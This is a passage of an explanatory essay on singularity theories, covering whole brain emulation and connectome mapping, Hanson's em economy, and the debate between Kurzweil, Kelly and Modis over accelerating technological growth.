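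The main objection to all these accounts is that they lack a measurable threshold. Davidson and colleagues can measure a software explosion in effective compute, and Drexler's critics can argue about how long a replicator takes to copy itself. But Sandberg calls the metasystem transition "largely qualitative" and says it is undefined without a detailed model of the parts. Von Neumann's minimum complexity also has no agreed value for real machines.

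Some of these writers give dates, but the dates don't come from their arguments about artificial life or networks. Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of this century if it needed only a few conceptual breakthroughs. They estimated from hardware trends that computers would match the brain's raw power by about 2025, but warned that software was much harder to predict. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 covers every route to the singularity, not just networks.

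Heylighen comes closest to deriving a date. He compares his account to a model in which technology raises the number of people the Earth can support, and more people improve technology faster. The result is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But population growth fell below that curve in the 1970s. Heylighen replies that people began to have fewer children and invest more in each, so technology can keep accelerating without a population boom. He may be right, but then past population figures no longer determine the date. The model also includes no measure of how much coordination makes a superorganism. Digital Gaia lacks a threshold too. About 20 billion devices are now online, and Vinge gave no way to tell whether that is enough.

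## Mind uploading: human minds run at high speed

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, has a clearer goal than the idea of a network that wakes up. Researchers would scan a particular brain in great detail and build a computer model that behaves as that brain would. They wouldn't have to invent a new kind of mind, because the emulated human, which Robin Hanson calls an "em", would start with the memories and skills of the person scanned. Emulation could lead to a singularity because people can speed up and copy software.

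*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for emulating a human brain on a computer. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a modern computer can imitate an old games console closely enough to run its games. The programmer has to know what each instruction of the old processor does, but not how the games work. Similarly, brain emulation needs a list of the brain's parts, a map of their connections, and rules for how each part changes over time. If these are right, memory and reasoning should appear in the model even if nobody can explain them. Researchers still need to understand the brain well enough to know which data matter and to test the result, but that requires much less than a theory of intelligence.

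A model that only produces the right behaviour is a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

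### From a brain to a program

The roadmap assumes that scanning destroys the brain, because scanning a living one in enough detail looked much harder. The procedure has six steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, which must keep everything the model will need in place.
2. Scan it. Machines cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, and electron microscopes photograph each slice. The thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.
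3. Reconstruct the wiring. Software lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another. People correct the mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
4. Assign each cell its behaviour. Researchers work out what type of cell it is, when it fires, and how its synapses change with experience. The scan has to contain enough clues, or recordings from living brains have to fill the gaps.
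5. Simulate the brain. A computer applies the rules to every part, over and over.
6. Give it a body. The model needs senses, muscles and surroundings, either simulated or through a robot. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this to take far less computing power than the brain, although a new em might need time to get used to its body.

### How much detail is enough

Step 5 works only if the model can leave out the finest details. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. Physicists can predict a laser's beam without following every atom, but they can't predict turbulence without following the small eddies, because these change the large ones. If small details in the brain change larger ones in this way at every scale, emulation is infeasible.

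The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. Most people at the workshop expected to need a level between 4 and 6. For four of the levels, the table gives the computing power needed to emulate a human brain, along with Sandberg and Bostrom's earlier and later estimates of the year when that much power would cost $1 million. The earlier estimate is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later one on the trend for ordinary computers.

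| Level | What the model includes | Calculations per second | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

A billion-dollar project could start 11 to 19 years sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 was enough. The 2019 date was much too early. The first supercomputer to manage 10¹⁸ calculations a second in standard scientific arithmetic arrived in 2022 and cost about $600 million. AI chips are cheaper for less precise arithmetic, but that much computing power still costs far more than $1 million.

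### Mapping brains

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, first in 1986 |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | 166,700, including the nerve cord | All |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, about 0.00007%, mostly uncorrected |

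The fly figure comes from a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord that an international team published in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, with 125 million connections. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories involved. At the same rate per neuron, a mouse brain would take about 18,000 years and a human brain about 23 million.

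Better software should greatly reduce the cost of mapping a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace.

The biggest result for mammals is a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) first recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices over 12 days, working in shifts around the clock in case the cutting machine went wrong. Photographing the slices took five microscopes six months. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, though people have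 corrected errors in only some of the neurons. In 1979 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, gave almost exactly this as his example of something it was no use asking for.

The same five microscopes would need more than two centuries to image a whole mouse brain. A 2023 Wellcome Trust plan, summarised in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, assumed 20 faster microscopes running for about five years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and correcting the map by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. The correction estimate may already be out of date, because Zanichelli and colleagues say the newest software cuts that cost to about the same as imaging.

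### Running a fly

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model of 127,400 neurons, built from an earlier map of a female fly's brain. Incoming signals raise or lower a model neuron's voltage according to the number of synapses, and the voltage gradually leaks away. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The researchers took nearly all the settings from earlier work and adjusted only one, the strength per synapse.

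When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. They also used light to activate 106 cell types in living flies. The feeding tube extended for 10 of the 11 types that the model had predicted would trigger it, and for 4 of the other 95. That makes the model 95% accurate, although always answering "no" would have been 87% accurate. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 cell types that worked, with only one false alarm.

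In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a program passes signals between the brain model and a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. The brain model steers the body, but separate software trained to imitate real flies moves the legs. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and what the virtual fly sees has little effect on what it does.

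Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed why such videos are weak evidence. They attached a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the connection between them until the fly walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Worms have no legs, so the walking must have come largely from the training. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model". In September, engineers trained the male fly map to play the video game *Doom* within days of its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Shiu's earlier experiments are much better evidence that wiring matters, because they predicted what particular cells would do and included a test with the wrong wiring.

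### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry. A connectome doesn't directly show how strong a synapse is or the properties that determine how readily a neuron fires. It often misses gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically. It also omits the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, for example when an animal is hungry. The fly model failed to predict the role of one cell type, probably because that type relies on such a chemical.

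A connectome also records a brain's connections at one moment, but not the rules by which they change. An em with fixed connections couldn't form lasting new memories, so it would be a poor worker however much it already knew.

Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for forty years, but they still lack many electrical measurements of its 302 neurons, and their models reproduce only basic behaviour over a few seconds. Even worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections, so combining one worm's wiring with another's neural activity is risky.

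The obvious solution is to record a living brain's activity and then map the same brain's wiring. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, usually too slowly to catch individual signals. Google's researchers have released early data on both activity and wiring from a single zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording to remain extremely difficult in mammals. They hope that scientists can learn from small animals how to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and then apply this to larger brains. Emulating a particular person would depend heavily on such predictions.

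The body may matter more than the roadmap assumed. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, published in June 2026. The neurons that move a body part get their strongest signals from sensors in the same part, and the central brain influences them only weakly. This finding is based on the wiring alone, so experiments still have to confirm it, and it may not apply to people.

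The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Fewer than 500 people work directly on it, so more money and staff could change that estimate.

### Speed and copying

A successful em would at first be no cleverer than the original person, but its owner could run it faster.

| Speed | Time for one subjective year | Time for a 40-year career | How long a tenth of a second feels |
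|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 year | 40 years | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 8.8 hours | 15 days | 100 seconds |
| 1,000,000 times | 32 seconds | 21 minutes | 28 hours |

A signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth through optical fibre. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that distances would seem to grow as minds sped up. An em running a million times faster than a human would wait more than a subjective day for a message to cross the world, and as long again for the reply.

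Faster ems are also more expensive to run. Running an em 1,000 times faster takes about 1,000 times the processing power, which could instead run 1,000 ems at human speed. The single fast em needs much less memory than 1,000 slower ones, but its chips have to exchange signals 1,000 times faster. Memory and the links between chips are already the main hardware limits on simulating mammals' brains. Faster thinking also may not bring equally fast progress, and Kevin Kelly calls the belief that it does "thinkism".

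Copying saves even more time. Raising and training a surgeon takes about 30 years, but a second copy of an em surgeon would need only another computer and a file transfer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that a human-scale model running in real time needs about 10¹⁹ calculations a second and 1–3 million gigabytes of memory. A link carrying a trillion bits per second could transfer that much data in two to seven hours.

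A leading AI chip holds 288 gigabytes, so one em would need about 3,500 to 10,000 of them for memory alone. Assuming a current price of $40,000 each, the chips would cost $140–420 million. Spread over five years, the cost per year is several hundred times a good annual salary. Ems would become cheap workers only if hardware became far cheaper or the model could be much simpler.

### Hanson's em economy

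In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson asked what would happen if people could upload minds before they could build human-level AI. He expected a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads.

Suppose an engineer who is an uploaded mind, or em, earns $50 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run. Each new copy makes a profit of $45 an hour, so people keep making copies. As more engineers compete for work, their pay falls until it is close to $5 an hour. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that human population would similarly grow until wages covered only bare subsistence. People take decades to raise new workers, but the number of ems could grow as fast as factories could make hardware. Human engineers would also have to accept about $5 an hour, so most people would need to live on investments, pensions or charity.

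Total wealth would still rise, because workers would no longer be scarce. In a standard simplified model of an economy,

output = *A* × *K*⁰·³ × *L*⁰·⁷

where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. If *K* doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 23%. If the extra factories also make enough computers to double the number of workers, output doubles. The economy can then grow as fast as factories and computers can produce more factories and computers.

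Hanson worked this out at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016). He suggested that the economy might double every month or so, based partly on how much growth had accelerated in past transitions. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years. Doubling every month would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. He expected a typical em to run about 1,000 times faster than a human. It would experience about 83 years between doublings, so its economy would seem to it to grow more slowly than ours does to us.

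Hanson thought that most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. Many copies would exist only for a few hours' work and then end or retire to a slower speed. He had argued in 1994 that selection would favour ems who valued life even when it was hard or short, because they would agree to be copied more. *Pattern Identity* quotes his suggestion that uploads might feel at home under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day.

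The fall in wages depends on competition. If a few companies owned all the good scans, they could limit copying and keep prices high. Governments could also ban copying or set a minimum wage for ems. Hanson would reply that places with fewer restrictions would grow much faster, but other countries might not tolerate that. Ems might also refuse to work, or become unstable after centuries of subjective experience. Employers could restart an earlier copy, but that wouldn't help with work that needs that much experience.

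The monthly doubling is harder to defend than the fall in wages. It requires mines, power stations and chip factories to expand as fast as the em population, and a chip factory now takes years to build. Ems could design better factories, but somebody would still have to build each new round of them within a month.

None of this depends on whether an em is the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom list three separate tests for an em: whether it can do a person's job, is conscious, and continues that person's life. Hanson's economy requires only that ems can do the job. The other two tests matter to anyone thinking of being uploaded, and consciousness would also matter morally if employers created and ended copies by the billion. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon who replaces a patient's brain with a simulation one thin layer at a time, so there is no obvious moment when the person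 stops existing. That makes survival seem more plausible, but two copies of the same em still can't both be the original person.

Hanson's condition that uploads come first now looks unlikely to be met. AI companies can already run many copies of a trained model, and these models do a growing share of skilled work, while the most complex brain anyone has fully mapped is a fly's. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the hope that emulations could provide large amounts of trustworthy human thinking while people develop superintelligence. If human emulation is decades away, it will probably come too late for that, unless AI greatly speeds up neuroscience or people slow AI down. Hanson's argument about wages would still hold, because it applies to any worker that people can copy cheaply. Even without uploads, pay would fall towards the cost of running AI systems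 if they could do every job for less than a human wage.

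## Kurzweil's accelerating curve and Kelly's reply that the singularity is always near

Kurzweil expects uploads, molecular factories and self-improving AI, and sees them all as products of one long acceleration. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published his objections to this view in 2006. Kurzweil replied within months, and twenty years later Kelly conceded part of the argument to a reader.

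### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that technology speeds up because people use each advance to make the next one. Engineers design new chips on computers that run on the old ones. Success also attracts money. Kurzweil points out that the computer industry of the 1940s was a handful of projects, but by 2005 it took in more than a trillion dollars a year, and its research spending had grown accordingly. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and regards it as a continuation of biological evolution, which also built each stage on the one before.

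In 2005 Kurzweil said that the pace at which people replace one basic technical approach with another was doubling every decade. He said the power of information technology, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys, was doubling about every year. From the first rate he concluded that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. This total assumes that each decade counts at the speed it reaches by its end. If the speed rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000 years, about a thousand times what the twentieth century achieved by the same measure.

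Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, argues that he can forecast technological progress as a whole even though nobody can forecast a single project. He compares it to a gas, which the laws of thermodynamics describe very reliably even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people, unlike molecules, can read forecasts and can fund a technology, ban it or lose interest in it.

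Kurzweil fits the acceleration into a history of six epochs. In the first four, information took shape in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. The singularity begins with the fifth, when human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, this merged intelligence spreads through the universe.

### Three revolutions and a merger

Kurzweil expected the merger to come from three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and "robotics", his name for human-level AI. Two of the three are well behind the schedule he gave in 2005.

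| Revolution | Forecast in 2005 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Peaks in the 2010s, when medicine can overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing | Heart disease and cancer are still the biggest killers |
| Nanotechnology | Matures in the 2020s, with tabletop machines that make almost anything | Nobody has built a nanofactory |
| Human-level AI | Good models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, and human-level machines by the end of the decade | Machines do much skilled work, but researchers have no such brain models |

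AI has come this far without the brain models. Kurzweil had partly allowed for that by saying that the brain was only one source of ideas for intelligent software, and that copying its methods mainly proved such software was possible.

The delay in nanotechnology matters more, because nanotechnology was supposed to join people to the machines. Billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries, exchange signals with its neurons and connect it to outside computers. The machine part of each person's mind would keep doubling in power while the biological part stayed the same, so by the 2030s most human thinking would be nonbiological. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeats that AI will therefore be an extension of people and not a competitor. But he now expects nanotechnology to mature in the 2030s. If human-level AI arrives on time and the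 robots don't, the machines will be separate from us for a time, perhaps a long time, and his reassurance won't apply during it.

### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who exchanges text with the computer and a person can't tell which is which. He first gave this date in 1999, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than the usual ones. With three years left, the forecast looks far less rash than it did in 1999.

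Human-level AI is "just the precursor", however. The singularity comes in 2045, when the machine intelligence that people create in a single year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation, which is simple enough to follow:

1. One brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Ten billion brains, a generous figure for humanity, do 10²⁶.
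2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new machines match all human brains together.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations a second. Each year's new machines then do 10³⁵, which is a billion times the human total.

The step from the second line to the third needs a billionfold improvement in some thirteen years, which is about thirty doublings, or one every five months. Kurzweil can get there only because he expects the doubling time to keep shrinking, and so far it hasn't. His 2024 book gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, and reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the 2005 book came out. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have given about 262,000 times as much. At one doubling every sixteen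 months, the thirty doublings take forty years, and the threshold moves from 2045 to the early 2070s. Spending ten times as much would bring it forward by only about four years. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule".

The threshold is also hard to justify. As AI Impacts observes, it is unclear why the early 2030s wouldn't already count, when each year's new computers would equal the capacity of the whole human race. Kurzweil answers that this would not yet be a profound enough expansion of intelligence, but he doesn't say what would happen at a billion times human capacity that wouldn't happen at one or a thousand times. A smaller problem is that he compares all living brains with the computers made in one year, when it would be more natural to compare them with all the computers in use. He also argues that the software will arrive in time because knowledge of the brain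 is growing exponentially, but he doesn't work out how much knowledge the software requires.

The 2024 book changes the criterion, predicting that by 2045 people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting them to computers. The date is the same, but the predicted change is perhaps a thousand times smaller. The earlier book does give one criterion that doesn't depend on a round number, which is that progress becomes too fast for an unenhanced human to follow. Human thinking speed is at least a fixed standard, but Kurzweil didn't calculate a date from it.

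Kurzweil's general record is of limited help. In 2010 he rated his own predictions 86% accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

### Do the curves bend?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, thinks that the curves will flatten long before they transform anything. In *The Singularity Myth*, he accused Kurzweil and his followers of "para-science" that neglects natural laws, precise definitions and estimates of error. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, builds his case on the logistic curve:

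*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *X* is the amount of growth so far, *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the date at which growth is half complete, and *a* sets the steepness of the curve. The rate of growth depends on how much has already happened and how much room remains. For example, a rabbit population in a fenced field grows faster as its numbers rise, until grass runs short. The early part of such a curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis calculates that the two differ by 15%, enough for most people to see, when the logistic has reached 13% of its ceiling. By then, only about a sevenfold increase remains.

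Modis applies this to what Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. He says an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. If "knee" instead means the moment when a technology starts to affect society seriously, he estimates from American oil, transistors and world population that it occurs at 7–13% of the ceiling. That leaves room for at most about a fourteenfold increase, which is far too little for a singularity.

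Kurzweil accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Modis reports two reasons Kurzweil gives for still expecting the singularity. The first is that the final limits of matter and energy are so remote that the singularity will arrive before we reach them. The second is that although individual technologies level off, new ones take over, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and the price of computing kept falling. Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which must level off too.

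That is probably true, but it leaves the timing open, and the record since 2012 favours Kurzweil. Modis got his limit of fourteenfold growth by choosing a ceiling and then judging where the curve's knee was. Computing was clearly affecting society by 2005, and by Kurzweil's figures its price-performance has since improved 11,200-fold. Modis also expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold. Nvidia's largest chip had about 7 billion in 2012, and its successors have more than 200 billion, though spread over two pieces of silicon. He thought internet use outside the United States and the European Union would reach a ceiling of 33% in ten years and stay there until poorer countries built the necessary infrastructure. About three-quarters of the world's people are now online. Even his oil curve, which showed American production in permanent decline, failed when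 a new technology, fracking, started a new curve and took production past its 1970 peak in 2018.

His third objection holds up better today. He argues that societies notice runaway trends and restrain them, often without any central decision, as they did with road deaths and AIDS. This again raises the problem with Kurzweil's comparison to a gas.

### Immortality, and minds that build minds

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly accepts that Kurzweil has found exponential growth across many fields, but gives four arguments against the conclusions Kurzweil draws from it.

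Kelly begins with the hope some people have of staying alive until the singularity, after which superintelligence would keep them alive forever. He compares this to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that Jesus will lift living believers straight into heaven. He replies that a person's self may not be portable to a computer, that people may not like the bodies engineers design for them, and that intelligence alone may not defeat death quickly. (He later called the belief that it could "thinkism".) These objections are reasonable, but they challenge the hope of immortality rather than the singularity itself, since machines could far surpass humans without saving anyone's life. Kurzweil's own claim is also slightly more careful than the one Kelly attacks, since he says that people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever.

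The second argument is that human minds may not be good enough to start the process. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant, but no chimpanzee can make a mind cleverer than its own. Kelly sorts minds by what they can build:

- A Type 1 mind can imagine another kind of intelligence but can't make one, even at its own level.
- A Type 2 mind can make an artificial mind as good as itself, but not a substantially better one.
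- A Type 3 mind can make a better mind, which is itself able to make a better one still.

An intelligence explosion needs Type 3, and Kelly says people merely assume they are Type 3. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) answers that chimpanzees lack the equipment for technology, because their thumbs don't pivot in a way that allows fine work and their cortex is too small. He says a few genetic changes gave humans a suitable thumb and a large enough cortex, and that people have already modelled parts of their own brains. This explains why chimpanzees build nothing, but Kelly could accept all of it and still ask whether humans are Type 2.

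His scheme grades only single minds, a weakness Kurzweil didn't mention. No individual can design a modern chip, let alone the software that runs on it, but large groups of people can do both. A civilisation of Type 1 minds might therefore be Type 3 as a whole. The scheme also treats the difference between types as permanent, although a Type 2 mind that could make unlimited fast copies of itself would have far more researchers to work on the next step.

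Since 2006, AI has begun to lead part of the work of developing its successors, so it is hard to maintain that people can only imagine other intelligences. Whether these intelligences are Type 3 depends on whether each generation can keep improving on the last. That is still uncertain, and Davidson and colleagues, for example, give it even odds for software. Kelly also mentions that greater minds might have to evolve slowly, in which case there could be superintelligence without an explosion.

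### Why the steep part is always now

The essay takes its title from the third argument. Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years and has done so for a very long time, starting from almost nothing. Call its present level *V*. Ten years ago it was *V*/2, so:

share of the whole rise that came in the last ten years = (*V* − *V*/2) / *V* = 1/2

Anyone who looks back along this curve, in any year, finds that half of all the growth in history happened in the previous decade and three-quarters in the previous two.

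| Year of the viewer | Level in that year | Level ten years before | Share of the whole rise in those ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1 | 0.5 | Half |
| 1950 | 32 | 16 | Half |
| 2000 | 1,024 | 512 | Half |

If all three viewers scale their charts to fit the page, they draw the same shape, with a long flat stretch and then a sudden climb at the right-hand edge. The viewer in 1950 sees a near-vertical rise. On the chart from 2000, the top of that rise is only 3% of the way up the page, and the curve now looks near-vertical at 2000. Kelly later added a figure by Philip Winston that extends a curve ten years at a time, and every point that once looked vertical becomes part of the flat stretch. Kelly concludes that the singularity is "a phantom" that appears whenever people look back on exponential growth.

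Kelly is right about a true exponential, and Kurzweil's two books illustrate his point. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the acceleration was just beginning to reach the knee of the curve. In 2024 he wrote that people had "entered the sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s. He had moved the bend almost two decades later, so it was still in the present.

Kelly considers only exponential growth. His argument would not apply to a feedback loop strong enough to produce hyperbolic growth, because the hyperbolic formula goes to infinity at a specific date.

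### The chart that counts down to today

Kelly's other exhibit is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart from Kurzweil's 2005 book. It plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a tenfold increase. The points fall close to a straight line.

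Along that line, the wait from each event to the next is roughly half the time between that event and the date of the chart. Life began almost four billion years ago, and complex cells followed about two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before the book, and the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the computer.

In *The Singularity*, a post for the *Washington Monthly*, Kevin Drum (2005) asked why the chart stops about thirty years before the book's publication. Drum agreed with Kurzweil about thinking machines and, at 46, was impatient to see them. He extended the line to the previous month, found that inventions as important as agriculture or the telephone should now be arriving about once a week, and asked, "So what happened?"

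The trouble comes from measuring time backwards from the present. If each wait is half the time remaining before today, an event 16 years ago is followed by another 8 years later, then another after 4 years, then 2, then 1. The waits keep halving and add up to 16 years, so infinitely many events have to fit in before the day the chart was drawn. Kurzweil's line therefore leads to 2005, when he drew it, rather than 2045, and if he had drawn it in another year, it would have led to that year. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, drawing the same chart in 1800 and finding that the singularity was due that year.

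Franklin's chart would have looked the same as Kurzweil's for old events, because moving the starting point by two centuries makes no visible difference to something that happened a million years ago. The recent end depends on what he chose to include, and people remember the recent past in more detail. On Kurzweil's chart, the whole industrial revolution is one point, and the telephone, electricity and radio share another, while the computer and the personal computer have one each. Someone in 1800 would probably have listed several steam engines separately. Kurzweil answers the charge that he chose events selectively by combining fifteen lists of key events from different authors and reference works, and he gets the same line. But these lists are all modern, so their compilers were looking back from nearly the same point in time.

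Modis had sorted most of those events into 28 milestones, which Kurzweil also used. Modis calculated that if the pattern is exponential, 2025 alone should have more milestones than the whole twentieth century. His examples from that century include the transistor and the structure of DNA. Naming several events on that scale from 2025 would be difficult.

Kelly identifies a real flaw in the chart but explains it wrongly. He writes that an exponential becomes a straight line on a log-log graph, where both axes are logarithmic. It becomes straight on a semi-log graph, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and the time axis is linear.

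| Type of chart | How a true exponential looks | Where it seems to shoot upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both axes ordinary | A curve that bends upwards | Wherever the chart ends |
| Semi-log, with ordinary time | A straight line | Nowhere |
| Log-log, with time counted back from today | A curve that flattens out towards today | Nowhere |

A straight line on the third kind of chart is therefore evidence of something other than exponential growth. Kelly also says that any log-log graph shows a singularity at the present, but his own example of exponential growth would disprove this. He treats two separate arguments as one. The first, about exponentials on ordinary charts, is sound whatever the data. The second is about one unusual chart, whose line points at the present because of how Kurzweil measured time.

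Kurzweil had already told Drum by email, and repeated to Kelly, that extending the log-log chart into the future is "utterly invalid" because its time axis never reaches zero. The chart shows only that change sped up in the past. He said a forecaster may extend a straight line only on a semi-log chart, and only after checking that nothing will stop the growth.

This deals with forecasts, but Drum hadn't made one. He extended the line over the thirty years up to September 2005, a period with plenty of inventions to check it against, and it failed there. If the pattern broke down over the most recent thirty years, it can't be a law of history. The title "Countdown to Singularity" also implies a forecast, which doesn't suit a chart from which nobody may infer anything about the future.

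### Equal doublings, unequal consequences

Kurzweil's better reply is that his metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, not the infinity at its centre, so "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He agrees with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere on the curve, but denies that its effects are the same everywhere.

His example is the internet. Its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000 in a year, then to 40,000 and 80,000, and only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings. The two stretches look identical on a semi-log chart, but the second added 70 million computers rather than 70,000 and changed how much of the world worked.

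In a parable from Kurzweil's 2005 book, lily pads on a lake double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water, goes on holiday, and returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings are enough, because they multiply the pads by 128. The growth curve has the same shape at every doubling, so the size of the lake determines which point is special.

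This is a good answer to Kelly's third argument. It shows that a definition like Kurzweil's needs some fixed quantity in the world for the growing one to overtake, as the lily pads overtake the lake. Total human brainpower would be a natural choice, but Kurzweil's calculation passes that in the early 2030s, and he places the singularity in 2045, when he expects a billion times as much.

He ends by agreeing "that the singularity is not a discrete event". This concedes less than it seems to, because Vinge, in a talk in September 2005, had already listed Kurzweil's book as an example of a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people could dispute. But it does mean that 2045 is the year when a smooth curve reaches a level Kurzweil picked, and someone who preferred 2035 or 2060 wouldn't be contradicting him about any fact.

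### A horizon that moves with the viewer

Before Kelly, Alexander Chislenko had also thought that the singularity might stay ahead of everyone. Commenting on Vinge's idea in a discussion that Hanson organised in 1998, he preferred the term "Concept Horizon". He explained that a horizon depends on the observer, so different people can reach it at different points, and its position is "ever-elusive". He had also watched enthusiasts plot runaway curves for population until it slowed down, then for energy use, expansion into space and computer power. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to that particular explosion. As a warning about extending curves, he recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

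Michael Lorrey made a similar argument that September in a mailing list discussion of Vinge's reply. He described the singularity as the horizon of anyone's view of the future. As technology makes people more intelligent, they can imagine more, so the horizon retreats as they approach. "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future", he wrote. "It will NEVER be reached." He added that the civilisation growing up around the internet was already beyond that horizon for some people alive in 1998.

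Lorrey reaches almost the same conclusion as Kelly, but for a different reason. Kelly's singularity stays near because of the shape of the curve, even if nobody becomes cleverer, while Lorrey's recedes only for people whose own minds improve. Kurzweil now takes a view similar to Lorrey's. In his 2024 book, the singularity is beyond our comprehension at our present level of intelligence, but people will enhance their thinking "quickly enough to adapt" as it happens. They would therefore never reach a horizon, which would be visible only to people who had not enhanced their thinking.

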